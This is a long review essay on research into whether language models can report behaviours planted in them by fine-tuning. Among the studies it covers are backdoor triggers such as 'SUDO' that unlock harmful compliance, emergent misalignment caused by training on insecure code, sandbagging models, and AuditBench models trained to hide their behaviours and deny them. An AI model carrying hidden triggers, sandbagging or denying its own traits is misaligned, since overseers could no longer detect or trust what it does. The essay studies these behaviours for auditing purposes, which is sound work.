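A model can also show a preference by choosing between pictures. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned a teacher to pick the panda from every pair of animal pictures, whatever it was asked, for example which image it would use as a logo. A comparison teacher picked the panda half the time. Both teachers then counted coloured shapes in other images and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. Students trained only on these images and numbers.

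The researchers later showed each student six animal pictures and asked questions such as which one it would keep. The student whose teacher preferred pandas chose the panda 40.4% of the time, against 30.5% for the comparison student. This was the largest effect in the study, and it occurred when the students had learned from numbers that were always the teacher's most probable choice. When the numbers were randomly sampled instead, the difference was only 1.6 points.

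Hatami and colleagues also asked the models to explain their choices. After removing animal names and the letters that labelled the pictures, they scored the overlap in content words between each student's explanation and the teacher's from 0 to 100. In the 334 cases where the teacher and both students picked the same picture, the teacher's student scored 14.5 and the comparison student 8.8. So training on numbers had changed the explanation even where the choice was the same.

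The scores are low, and most of the student's wording differed from the teacher's. Hatami and colleagues point out that a change to the weights can affect many outputs at once, and that similar wording does not show that the student has acquired the teacher's reasoning. The explanations are therefore poor evidence about why the student picks pandas. To explain its extra panda choices correctly, the student would have to mention the numbers it trained on, much as the people who said "Tide" in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment would have had to mention "ocean" and "moon".

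### A favourite from random numbers

In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's stated favourite animal without using a teacher model that favoured any animal. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 20,000 replies filled with numbers between 0 and 999 from an ordinary random number generator. They used the gradients to estimate how much training on each number pushed this model towards answering "elephant" instead of 16 other animals. They then trained a fresh copy on the same replies but left some of the numbers out of the training loss, which they call masking.

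The original model named elephants in 17% of its answers. When Long and Paulo masked the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants, the figure rose to 80%. When they masked the 27% that pushed hardest towards elephants, the figure fell almost to zero. Masking numbers at random had little effect. The same method raised the share of answers naming cats from 2% to 54%, but raised the shares for snakes, dragons and orangutans to only 6–8%.

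The result depends on many numbers, not a few special ones. Long and Paulo ranked the numbers from most to least favourable to elephants and masked one tenth of the ranking at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% as they moved down the ranking. The numbers that worked differed between models and between two runs of the same training recipe, so they carry no meaning about elephants that another model could pick up. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and do not know why it succeeds.

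Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* describes a simpler case, with no training. Given a system prompt instructing it to love the number 087, a model became more likely to name "owl" as its favourite animal.

In neither case did the model have a love of elephants or owls to inherit. The Llama student could still have a preference for elephants, because a preference can have a strange cause. But Long and Paulo selected the numbers by their effect on answers to favourite-animal questions, then tested the student on questions of the same kind. The method can make "elephant" a more likely answer without first giving the model anything else that people would associate with liking elephants.

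### Could saying "owl" be the whole preference?

One could argue that a trait this simple consists only of the answers the model gives. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) defines such a bias as a target string, such as "owl". It counts the bias as transferred if training on the teacher's data makes the string more probable, on a set of questions about favourites, than it is in both the original model and a comparison student. Anthropic, which develops Claude, also describes a student that answers "owl" more often as having an "increased preference for owls". A language model never keeps an owl or goes looking for one, so its preference can't show in those ways. Even a person's favourite colour may be little more than what they say when asked.

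The reply is reasonable as a choice of definition. On a dispositional account, a tendency to name owls is a real disposition, and it can be called a preference as long as everyone understands that it concerns one kind of answer. But the same answer can accompany different tendencies elsewhere. As a group, students of the cat-hating teacher named cats as loved in 39% of answers and as hated in 20%, so if the preference consists only of naming cats, they both love and hate them.

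A better version of the reply would define preferring cats as naming them when asked about love and not naming them when asked about hate. This excludes the student that named cats as hated in 60% of its answers. It might still count the other two as cat-lovers, despite their teacher, which a defender of the reply could accept. But under this definition, a tester can't establish the preference from the stated favourite alone.

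The narrow definition also doesn't cover other behaviour. By this definition, the students of the crimson-loving teacher prefer crimson, but that is no reason to expect them to produce crimson pictures. This may matter little for favourite colours, but it matters more for a trait like risk-taking, where people ask because they want to know which bets the model will choose.

### A preference that isn't there and a trait that is

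A tester who relies on stated favourites can mistake a concept that has become more available to a model for a preference. In the cat experiment, when asked about a loved animal, a student of the cat-loving teacher had a 42% chance of answering "cat", compared with 8% for the original model and 39% for a student of the cat-hating teacher. The answer is therefore fair evidence that training changed something to do with cats, but almost no evidence that the change was a liking. For crimson, the answer was about 22 times as likely from a student of the loving teacher as from a student of the hating teacher, compared with 1.08 times for cats, so it did help distinguish liking from hatred. A tester who has only the student doesn't know which case applies. Asking which animals it hates helps, but would have identified only one of the three students of the cat-hating teacher.

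The other mistake is to miss a trait. A tester would make it with the students of the owl-hating teacher, because they never named owls as their favourite. With the vermilion student, a tester would record a liking for scarlet. In both cases the stated favourite does not show the change, but comparing log-probabilities can reveal it if the tester thinks to check the right word.

Some students may also give weak results because they never acquired the trait. *Subliminal Steering* used probabilities instead of sampled answers and still found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models. Bad luck in sampling can't explain the weak results in the other three.

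## Experiments that plant a behaviour and ask the model to describe it

A self-description such as "I take risks" is easier to check than a stated favourite, because a tester can offer the model bets. Experimenters can also plant the behaviour by training it into the model, so they know the true answer in advance. The results of these experiments conflict. Some models describe what they learned even though their training never described it, but a model that learned to leave five ingredients out of its recipes became less likely to name them.

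### Trained on gambles, asked about risk

The best evidence that models can describe a planted behaviour comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues. They trained some copies of GPT-4o to pick the riskier of two options, and other copies to pick the safer one on the same questions. Any consistent difference in how the two groups describe themselves must therefore come from the choices they learned to make.

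The researchers then asked seven questions, each in several wordings. When asked for one word describing their attitude to risk, the risk-seeking models answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The risk-averse models always answered "cautious", and the original GPT-4o gave a mixture led by "balanced" and "cautious". One question tested for the trait indirectly. It stated that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked something unrelated, such as why cats purr. Across the seven questions, the risk-seeking models gave the more risk-seeking answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern on all but one.

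Betley and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions reflect how strongly a model learned the behaviour. They trained more models on the same data at different learning rates, then compared each model's rating of its own risk-taking, from 0 to 100, with its choices between 250 random pairs of lotteries. Among models trained on the same answers, the correlation was 0.45 in one group and 0.67 in the other. The 0.45 correlation is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74.

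But the ratings are a poor measure of how often a model gambles. Betley and colleagues trained some models on very few examples, and the models in this table saw each example once.

| Model | Probability of choosing the riskier lottery | Rating of its own risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 56% | 2.9 |
| Trained on 32 risk-averse answers | 10% | 2.0 |
| Trained on 32 risk-seeking answers | 98% | 57.4 |
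| Trained on 128 risk-seeking answers | 95% | 21.5 |

The original model rated itself as almost completely risk-averse but chose the riskier lottery slightly more than half the time, perhaps because it was picking the higher average payout. The risk-averse model gave nearly the same rating. That rating was accurate, but it isn't evidence that the model noticed its training, because the original model's rating was already close to zero. The two risk-seeking models behaved alike but rated themselves 36 points apart, so the rating doesn't show how often a model will gamble. A rise from 3 to 57 is still good evidence that training pushed a model towards risk.

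### Bold, and so is my friend Lucy

The training also changed how the models described other people. When asked about "my friend Lucy", risk-seeking models tended to call her risk-seeking too, though less strongly than they described themselves. Some of their apparent self-description was therefore a general tendency to describe anyone as risk-seeking.

Betley and colleagues removed almost all of this effect by adding to the training data questions about six other characters, including Scarlett Johansson and "my friend Janet", with answers from the original GPT-4o. The models trained on this mixture still described themselves as risk-seeking, though slightly less strongly, and described Janet much as the original model did. They also gave ordinary descriptions of Freddie Mercury and "a family doctor", who weren't in the added data. This rules out the simplest sceptical explanation, that training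 made risk words more likely in every answer. But training could have associated those words with "you" without giving the model any way to observe itself.

Another experiment planted a goal by training the secret-word models to play Make Me Say, a game in which one player tries to get the other to say a certain word without saying it first. The training conversations stop before the word appears, so a model whose word is "bark" is trained on talk of dogs and trees but never on "bark" itself. When the researchers asked the trained models which of 100 words they were trying to get the user to say, the models gave the right one a probability above 0.9.

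In a version with two characters, the assistant had one secret word and a fictional system called Quanta-Lingua had another. The models could tell which word belonged to whom, but they seemed to find facts about themselves harder to learn. The researchers asked who would steer a conversation towards a given word, and offered the right answer alongside an invented name that fitted the word, such as "RingBot" for "ring". The models gave the right answer a probability of 0.40 when it was Quanta-Lingua and 0.18 when it was "you". The original GPT-4o gave 0.01 in both cases. Betley and colleagues suspect this is because models already have fixed ideas about themselves and none about Quanta-Lingua. A model with special access to its own traits should have shown the opposite pattern.

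### Knowing that there is a trigger

The models whose secret word depended on a code gave a probability of 0.95 to having a trigger of this kind, compared with 0.75 for models without one. If we treat these figures as rates of answering yes, a model with a trigger is only about 1.3 times as likely to say yes as a model without one, but a model without a trigger is five times as likely to say no (0.25 against 0.05). A no would therefore be stronger evidence than a yes, provided nobody had trained the model to deny having a trigger.

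Naming the trigger is much harder, and the models failed at it. Betley and colleagues attribute this to the reversal curse, in which a model that learns to go from A to B often can't go from B to A. The training always presents the trigger before the behaviour, so the model practises only that direction.

In smaller models, even the first result may not hold. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to gamble only when a trigger was present. It followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples, but answered questions about whether it had a trigger less accurately than the original model did. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, planted triggers in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One trigger was the word "SUDO", which made the model comply with harmful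 requests. When asked to guess their triggers, the models scored zero for overlap with the real ones. Adding training examples with the response before the prompt raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042 out of 1, even when the researchers counted the best of 200 guesses. Shen and colleagues note earlier reports that such reversed examples had worked on larger models.

### Insecure code and false trivia

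Researchers have also planted behaviours that are more worrying for users. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model Betley and colleagues trained on code with security flaws could state, "The code I write is insecure."

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either insecure code or false answers to trivia questions. Both kinds of data can make a model harmful on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse this effect by training the models on secure code or correct answers. At each stage, they scored the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as harmless or harmful. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between measured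 and self-rated harm was 0.79.

The correlation is strong, but the self-ratings were least accurate after the repair. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on false trivia had an average measured harm of 0.71, which fell to 0.43 after training on correct answers. Their self-rated harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14, so a tester who relied on the ratings would have judged the repair a success. Only the largest model had mostly recovered, with a measured harm of 0.18. The two smaller ones were still much more harmful than they rated themselves.

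Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt. A model that is harmful once in ten replies could truthfully call itself mostly harmless. The agreement before the repair is also open to doubt. A model playing a villain will say villainous things, including "I am harmful", so its self-rating may be another instance of the behaviour.

### One vector for the behaviour and the description

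Betley and colleagues didn't study what happens inside the models. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that produces both the behaviour and the description. They used LoRA at rank 1, on a single weight matrix in one layer. At this rank, *B* is a single column *b* and *A* is a single row *a*ᵀ, so the layer's output for an input *x* becomes

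$$W'x = Wx + s\,(a^{\top}x)\,b$$

The input affects only how much of *b* the correction adds, not its direction. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in the earlier example, training would adjust 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

With only this small change, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 described itself as risk-seeking in 100% of its answers after training on gambles. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on insecure code said that it wrote insecure code in 85% of its answers to questions like "Do you write secure or insecure code?" LoRA at rank 32 on every layer gave 100% and 82% on the same tests. In the Make Me Say game, the small change did worse than LoRA, with 66% against 72% for the word "ring" and 56% against 68% for "spring". The figures for the small change come from whichever layer worked best, so they slightly overstate its performance.

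Bozoukov and colleagues then replaced the correction with a constant steering vector. A vector extracted from the LoRA gave 76% for insecure code, and one trained directly gave 87%. Since a rank-1 correction can add only one direction anyway, the new finding is that the amount added needn't depend on the input.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that training tends to find a single direction, because they used rank 64. A rank-64 correction can push activations in many directions, but theirs pushed them along almost the same line for every token they checked, including tokens in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For a model trained to avoid risk, the words most closely aligned with this direction included "cautious", "lowering", and words for "reduce" in Chinese and Japanese. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already had an internal representation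 of caution or risk that many of its processes use, and that fine-tuning simply amplifies it.

If so, the gambling and the word "bold" could have a common cause, without any self-observation. This would also explain the correlations that Betley and colleagues found among models with the same training data, since a stronger vector would increase both the gambling and the rating.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the vector result differently. It holds that describing a learned tendency requires privileged access to one's own internals, and takes the result as a sign of an introspective mechanism. On this reading, the vector changes the behaviour and another process detects the vector. That is possible, but the result doesn't favour it, because adding the vector would change the behaviour and the description together on either reading. Neither Wang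 and colleagues nor Bozoukov and colleagues tested for causal dependence by changing the gambling alone, which could tell the two readings apart.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness* also describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT-4o models to make choices using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models could report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. This result is harder to explain by a common cause, because a model is unlikely to already have a concept for a random set of weights. But training could still have made each attribute more or less prominent, both when the model chooses and when it rates how much the attribute matters.

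### Separate vectors for risk and code

Bozoukov and colleagues also tested whether learning to describe one behaviour helps a model describe another. They trained separate copies of one Qwen model on gambles and on insecure code. Adding a risk vector made the model report writing insecure code in only 18–22% of its answers, and adding a code vector made it describe itself as risk-seeking in 10–11%. Removing the component shared by the two kinds of vector barely affected either self-description.

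They describe the vectors as nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so some of these vectors were weakly related. The removal test is better evidence that the overlap doesn't matter.

Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models adopt separate "self-aware personas" rather than having a unified awareness of themselves. A common cause of the behaviour and the self-report would produce the same pattern, since turning up the concept of risk shouldn't make a model talk about insecure code. But the pattern doesn't rule out a general ability to observe oneself. If the original model already had that ability, fine-tuning would only need to supply something new to observe, and the learned vectors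 would differ because risk and insecure code are different.

### Five missing ingredients

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained models to leave five ingredients out of recipes. He had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write recipes for 900 dishes, replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with fixed substitutes, and fine-tuned the model on the edited recipes. For comparison, he trained other copies by reinforcement learning, rewarding each recipe for every one of the five ingredients it left out. Neither kind of training included a stated rule. He then tested the models on 100 new dishes.

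| Test | Original model | Trained on edited recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits all five from the ingredients it says it would use | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Includes at least one in a professional chef's version | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Average number it lists as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names at least one when told it was trained to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% |

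The original model had no constraints to report. It used at least one of the five ingredients in 96% of dishes, so it was usually wrong when it listed them as things it would avoid. The fall from 0.48 to 0.16 is therefore not a loss of self-knowledge, contrary to Agarwal's conclusion that training for compliance eroded the model's ability to report its constraints. The result does show that training failed to create self-knowledge, at least in a form that this question could bring out. The maximum of five is also too high for most dishes, because few traditional recipes call for all five.

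The chef results suggest that the trained models learned to avoid writing the words in any discussion of food. A model that had learned "I don't use garlic" could still say that a chef does, but the trained models rarely did. The same change would make a model avoid garlic in recipes and keep it from reporting that it does. Suppose the original model includes garlic in 80% of its recipes and in 10% of its lists of things it avoids, and training divides the odds of writing "garlic" by 50 in both places. Garlic would then appear in about 7% of recipes and 0.2% of the lists.

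Agarwal tried to teach the distinction by rewarding some copies for leaving the ingredients out of their own recipes and including them in a chef's. These copies used the ingredients almost everywhere and had only 3% compliance. Yet they listed the most ingredients as avoided, an average of 0.76 out of five. The score therefore seems to reflect how freely a model writes the ingredients' names, whether or not it avoids the ingredients.

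### Predicting a dish without stating the rule

A model trained to avoid mentioning garlic may be unable to list that rule but still predict what it will do in a particular case, such as which ingredients it would put in a curry. To list the rule, it has to write "garlic", which training has made unlikely. The prediction only requires it to name the ingredients it would use, and the same training helps it leave garlic out.

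Agarwal's compliance test is a self-prediction of this kind, because it asks what the model would include if someone asked it to cook the dish. The trained models left out all five ingredients in 90–92% of these answers and in 94–96% of the recipes they wrote on request, so their predictions were about right. But predicting an ingredient list is nearly the same task as writing one. A model could therefore pass by leaving out the ingredients as usual, without observing itself, just as a model that favours owls can answer "owl".

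Agarwal measured self-prediction separately. When asked what it would personally use in each dish, a model correctly predicted whether each of the five ingredients would be missing from its recipe 87.8% of the time. He also trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the same thing from the model's internal activations before it began to write. The best probe was correct 83.8% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient gave 77.4%.

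Agarwal's figures don't support his conclusion that the model had access to its constraints and failed only at listing them. The model in this comparison left garlic out of only 19% of its recipes, but a model that omits all five ingredients from 90% of its recipes must omit garlic from at least 90%. The 87.8% therefore can't apply to either of the compliant models, and Agarwal doesn't say which model it applies to.

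The comparison with the probe would be hard to interpret in any case. The model answers by writing out a list of ingredients, while the probe gets the activations at one token in one layer. The probe's advantage over guessing also came almost entirely from soy sauce and sugar. As Agarwal notes, these are the ingredients whose use varies most between cuisines, so the probe may have detected the kind of dish rather than the constraint.

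The study is small. It covers one model, five ingredients and 100 test dishes, with one wording for each test. Agarwal repeated the main training three times but the probe experiment only once.

### Why do the results disagree?

Model size alone may not explain the difference between the results of Betley and colleagues, who mostly used GPT-4o, and those of Agarwal, who used a much smaller model. Gemma models with 9 and 12 billion parameters also described themselves as risk-seeking, so a small model can give a simple description of itself. Size may matter more for naming triggers, where the reported successes came from larger models with extra training.

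The type of training doesn't explain the disagreement either. Agarwal tested this directly and found that reward-based training lowered the listing score more than imitation did. But training on edited recipes, which is imitation like the training in the risk experiment, also failed to produce accurate lists.

A lack of examples showing them how to describe themselves may not explain why Agarwal's models failed. The risk-seeking models had no such examples and did well. When Agarwal mixed 20 question-and-answer examples naming all five ingredients into the 900 recipes, the listing score stayed at 0.16. Other researchers, however, have since trained models specifically to report their behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which takes that approach, describes the ability as unreliable without such training.

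No one has separately tested the other differences. One is that the word "bold" sums up the risk-seeking behaviour, but no ordinary word covers garlic, butter, cream, soy sauce and sugar. If descriptions depend on strengthening an existing concept, as Wang and colleagues suggest, an arbitrary list should be harder to report than a familiar trait. Plunkett's experiment used random weights, which is evidence against this explanation, though its models were larger.

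The questions also differed in how much of the answer they contained. "Do you prefer risk or safety?" includes both possible answers, and the secret-word question listed the right word among its 100 options. Agarwal's models had to name the ingredients without such options. Asking "Do you cook with garlic?" would remove that obstacle, because the model could answer no without writing "garlic".

The most promising explanation is that the risk training made the relevant words more likely and the recipe training made them less likely. The results for the chef's recipes and for the copies that had gone back to using the ingredients both fit this, but they come from the same small study. A direct test would train the same Llama model to add five unusual ingredients to every dish, then ask it to list what it adds. If it could, Agarwal's result probably came from training that made the words less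 likely, and if it couldn't, the model probably has trouble turning a habit into a list.

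## Experiments that train models to report on themselves

Agarwal's recipe models failed to describe their own habits, but they had almost no practice at it and might have learned with training. Other researchers have trained models to report on themselves, using questions whose answers the researchers knew, and then asked about behaviour that the training did not cover.

### Predicting the second character of a reply

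Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own replies. They gave a model a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" and recorded a property of its reply, for example that the second character of "Fuji" is "u". They then fine-tuned the model to name that property when asked what it would have replied. After training it on 30,000 examples, they tested it on six new kinds of prompt, asking about properties it had practised. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6%, about what it would get by always giving the most common answer, to 49.4%.

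A model could improve this much just by learning patterns in the records. To test for this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the first model's records and compared the two.

| Model whose replies are predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More training examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. For the older GPT-3.5, the self-prediction advantage was only 0.8 points.

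GPT-4o's predictions of its own replies also changed when the replies did. After training it to make these predictions, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. On new prompts where this fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o's replies, its predictions matched the new replies 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

Ordinary fine-tuning can produce a simpler version of this result. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer each of 500 questions with a randomly assigned word. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", which it had never practised. It may just have learned to associate each question with its word. That can't fully explain the GPT-4o result, because GPT-4o was tested on new prompts.

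The method failed on longer replies. Models could not learn to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the main character's name in a story they would write. This fits the self-simulation explanation, because a network probably can't simulate a whole review before it answers. The training also did not consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge.

In one task, which was closer to a trait than the others, Llama learned to predict whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behavior, was right 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own tendency to change answers when questioned.

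*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model might predict itself better than another model could, even without introspecting, because any two models differ in their training data and in what they learn easily. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgements about grammar tracked their own word probabilities no better than those of other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that a model has special access to the concepts it has learned, but denies that accurate self-prediction shows the model is aware of its own processing.

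### One reporting adapter for hundreds of models

A tester can check how a model responds to a prompt by running the prompt, so a self-report would be more useful if it described a habit that nobody has thought to test for. *Introspection Adapters* presents a way to train models to give such reports.

The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune hundreds of copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, most with a single planted behaviour. One copy mentions tidal pools whatever the topic, and another plays down fire risks. They had a true first-person description of each copy, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead."

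They then trained one more LoRA correction, the introspection adapter, across all these copies. If Δᵢ is the correction that gives copy *i* its behaviour and *R* is the adapter's correction to the same weight matrix, the network that answers questions uses

$$W'_i = W + \Delta_i + R$$

Training adjusts only *R*, to make each copy's true description more probable. Because *R* is the same for every copy and most of the questions are general, the network has to rely on Δᵢ to identify the right description.

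In a second stage, the adapter produced reports for copies left out of the first stage. Another language model scored each report from 1 to 10 against the truth, and further training made higher-scoring reports more likely than lower-scoring ones. The aim was to reduce invented behaviours in the reports.

The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have worrying behaviours, such as secretly favouring one country's interests, and to deny having them. An AI investigator questioned each model with the adapter attached and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

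The adapter's own reports were graded correct at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but the grading was lenient. The grader was instructed to accept "I have issues with response length" for a model that writes too much, and a report of constantly mentioning animal welfare for a model that withholds information from users who might harm animals. A report graded correct may therefore identify only the general subject of a behaviour.

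False reports are common. When the researchers attached the adapter to the original Llama model, many of the behaviours the model reported came from the adapter's training examples. They also tried a version of the adapter on two models trained to sandbag, or do worse on purpose. These models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. A sandbagging model is therefore only about twice as likely to make such a claim in any one reply. The researchers had no harmless model of the same size for comparison, so the true false-alarm rate could be different.

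### A new adapter for each model

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found that it is hard to predict whether an introspection adapter will succeed. They tested one on two Qwen models with similar planted behaviours. The adapter produced a correct report for every question with a model that inserts French phrases into English replies, but for none with a model that switches entirely to French. When they planted the first behaviour again with different LoRA settings, the success rate fell from 100% to 10%.

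As an alternative, the researchers train a separate adapter for each model, using its fine-tuning data. This doesn't require a collection of models with known behaviours. They first find a direction *v* for what the model learned. To do this, they take the model's activations just before it replies and subtract the average for ordinary prompts from the average for prompts in the fine-tuning data.

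They then train the adapter on 37 general questions paired with the start of an answer, such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". The training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \max(0,\ 0.2 - \cos(h, v)) + 10\,\max(0,\ \tau - \cos(h, s))$$

where *h* is the activations while the model answers, and the last two terms are averages over several layers. The first term keeps the answer in ordinary language, and the second pushes the activations towards the learned behaviour. That push alone can make a French-switching model reply in French instead of saying that it does, much as the answer "owl" can be an instance of a trait instead of a report of one. The third term prevents this. Its direction *s* comes from 168 pairs of answers, in which one answer describes a style and the other uses it, and *τ* is the lowest similarity to *s* that goes unpenalised.

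Kutsyk and Zieliński tested both kinds of adapter on seven models with planted behaviours, such as slipping poisonous ingredients into fish recipes, and on one control model with none. They asked each model 100 general questions, five times each. A language model judged whether each reply described the planted behaviour or, for the control, a harmless tendency to give thorough answers. A question counted as a hit if at least one of its five replies did. The average hit rate was 0.66 for the new adapters and 0.39 for the introspection adapter.

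Counting the best of five replies makes the rates look high. If each reply independently matches with probability *p*, the hit rate is

$$1 - (1-p)^5$$

A hit rate of 0.66 then requires only about one correct reply in five.

The new adapters also produced fewer false reports. Across the eight models, 29% of their replies described a distinctive behaviour other than the target, compared with 59% for the introspection adapter. Kutsyk and Zieliński call these false reports hallucinations and say the new adapters roughly halve the rate. When they used labels from independent raters instead, the reduction was smaller, at about 23–41%.

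The new method also has an advantage in the comparison because it uses the model's fine-tuning data. An auditor with that data could find the poisoned recipes by reading it. A report is more useful if it describes how the behaviour has spread beyond the data. One model, trained only on false trivia answers, began to give false answers more generally. The judge counted 420 of its 500 replies as describing this wider tendency, but raters agreed with only about 30% of such judgements across the models they checked.

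There is better evidence that the reports depend on what the model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the French-switching model at five points in its training and made a new adapter for each, using the same dataset every time. The hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had barely learned to switch, and rose above 0.50 once it had mostly learned to.

### Right behaviour, invented trigger

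The French-switching model replies in French only when the prompt contains a particular nonsense marker. An adapter can make the model report that it switches to French, but not what triggers the switch. Kutsyk and Zieliński scored the reports only on whether they described the behaviour, and say that the correct ones from both methods often included false triggers, such as "when the user greets me in Spanish". A tester who tried a Spanish greeting would see no French and might dismiss a report that was right about the behaviour.

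The two sandbagging models gave similar reports. They often claimed to fail on a certain subject unless the user supplied a password, which is a pattern found in the adapter's training examples. Many of the descriptions in those examples include a condition, so the adapter may have learned that a report should have one. The opening "in some replies, I" could also lead the models to include a condition.

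In another test, *Introspection Adapters* used nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The method identified the harmful compliance at least once for seven of them, but the reports never mentioned the cipher. The researchers point out that the cipher's name appeared only in users' messages, which fine-tuning had not trained the models to produce. The models that Betley and colleagues trained had a similar weakness, since they could go from a trigger to its behaviour but not from a behaviour to its trigger.

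### A report that changes what it describes

Training a model to report a habit can change the habit. Suppose a model puts owls in 40 of every 100 bedtime stories, and a developer fine-tunes it to answer "40" when asked for this number. If the training also raises the number to 55, the model's answer describes how it behaved before the training.

The developer could go back to the original model and train it to answer "55" instead. Suppose this version puts owls in 60 stories, so the error has shrunk from 15 to 5. If *f*(*y*) is the number of owl stories after training the original model to report *y*, the report is true only when

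$$f(y) = y$$

Such a value is called a fixed point. If *f* is a straight line through the two results above, the fixed point is 62.5, and each further round gets closer to it. Repeating the process doesn't always work, though. If *f*(*y*) were 100 − *y*, the developer would go back and forth between 40 and 60.

Blandfort and Pawar looked for this effect in four models. They showed each model some yes-or-no questions and trained it to predict how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with yes, using its measured rate as the correct answer. They then measured each model's bias towards yes, meaning how much more often it claims a behaviour when doing so requires a yes rather than a no. The table compares the trained models' predictions with their bias before and after training, on question categories left out of the training.

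| Model | Average change in bias | Correlation with old bias | Correlation with new bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.269 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.117 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.051 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.042 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Qwen's predictions fit its earlier behaviour better than its new behaviour, as in the owl example. Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better, although Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama also partly describes the model it used to be. Training on self-reports can leave them out of date, but it doesn't always. A correlation may not reveal the problem, because a model that understated every rate by 15 points would still rank the categories correctly.

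The improvements were narrow. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict properties of single replies, as in the "Fuji" example, Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But in broader tests, the correlation between the rates Llama reported for itself and its measured behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Training on rates improved self-reports in a test of discrimination, but not consistently in tests of capability or of giving way to users.

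Part of the gain on discrimination came from training making Gemma more typical, not from self-knowledge. The correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41, but the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, which leaves a gain of 0.29 specific to Gemma. These results count against Perez and Long's hope that practice on questions with checkable answers will make a model accurate on questions whose answers can't be checked.

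Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that training can teach a network to report on its reply to one prompt because the network computes that reply in a single pass. No single pass contains a rate across many situations, so they suggest training can only teach the network to memorise which rate goes with which kind of question. This may also explain why adapters can report planted behaviours they were not trained on. If LoRA adds nearly the same vector to a model's activations in every pass, as Wang and colleagues found for risk, the adapter can read that vector in each pass, but an ordinary trait may leave no such vector.

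### Testimony or an instrument reading?

Knowing a thermometer's error rate is enough to trust its readings, but trusting a witness's testimony also depends on her having some access to what she describes.

Reports from both kinds of adapter are closer to instrument readings than to introspection. Their use of "I" is not evidence of self-knowledge, because the researchers wrote the first-person descriptions for one method and located the behaviour's direction themselves for the other. *Can LLMs Introspect?* gives the extreme example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state passes a threshold. The state would cause the statement, which could be reliable, but nothing would be monitoring the state as such.

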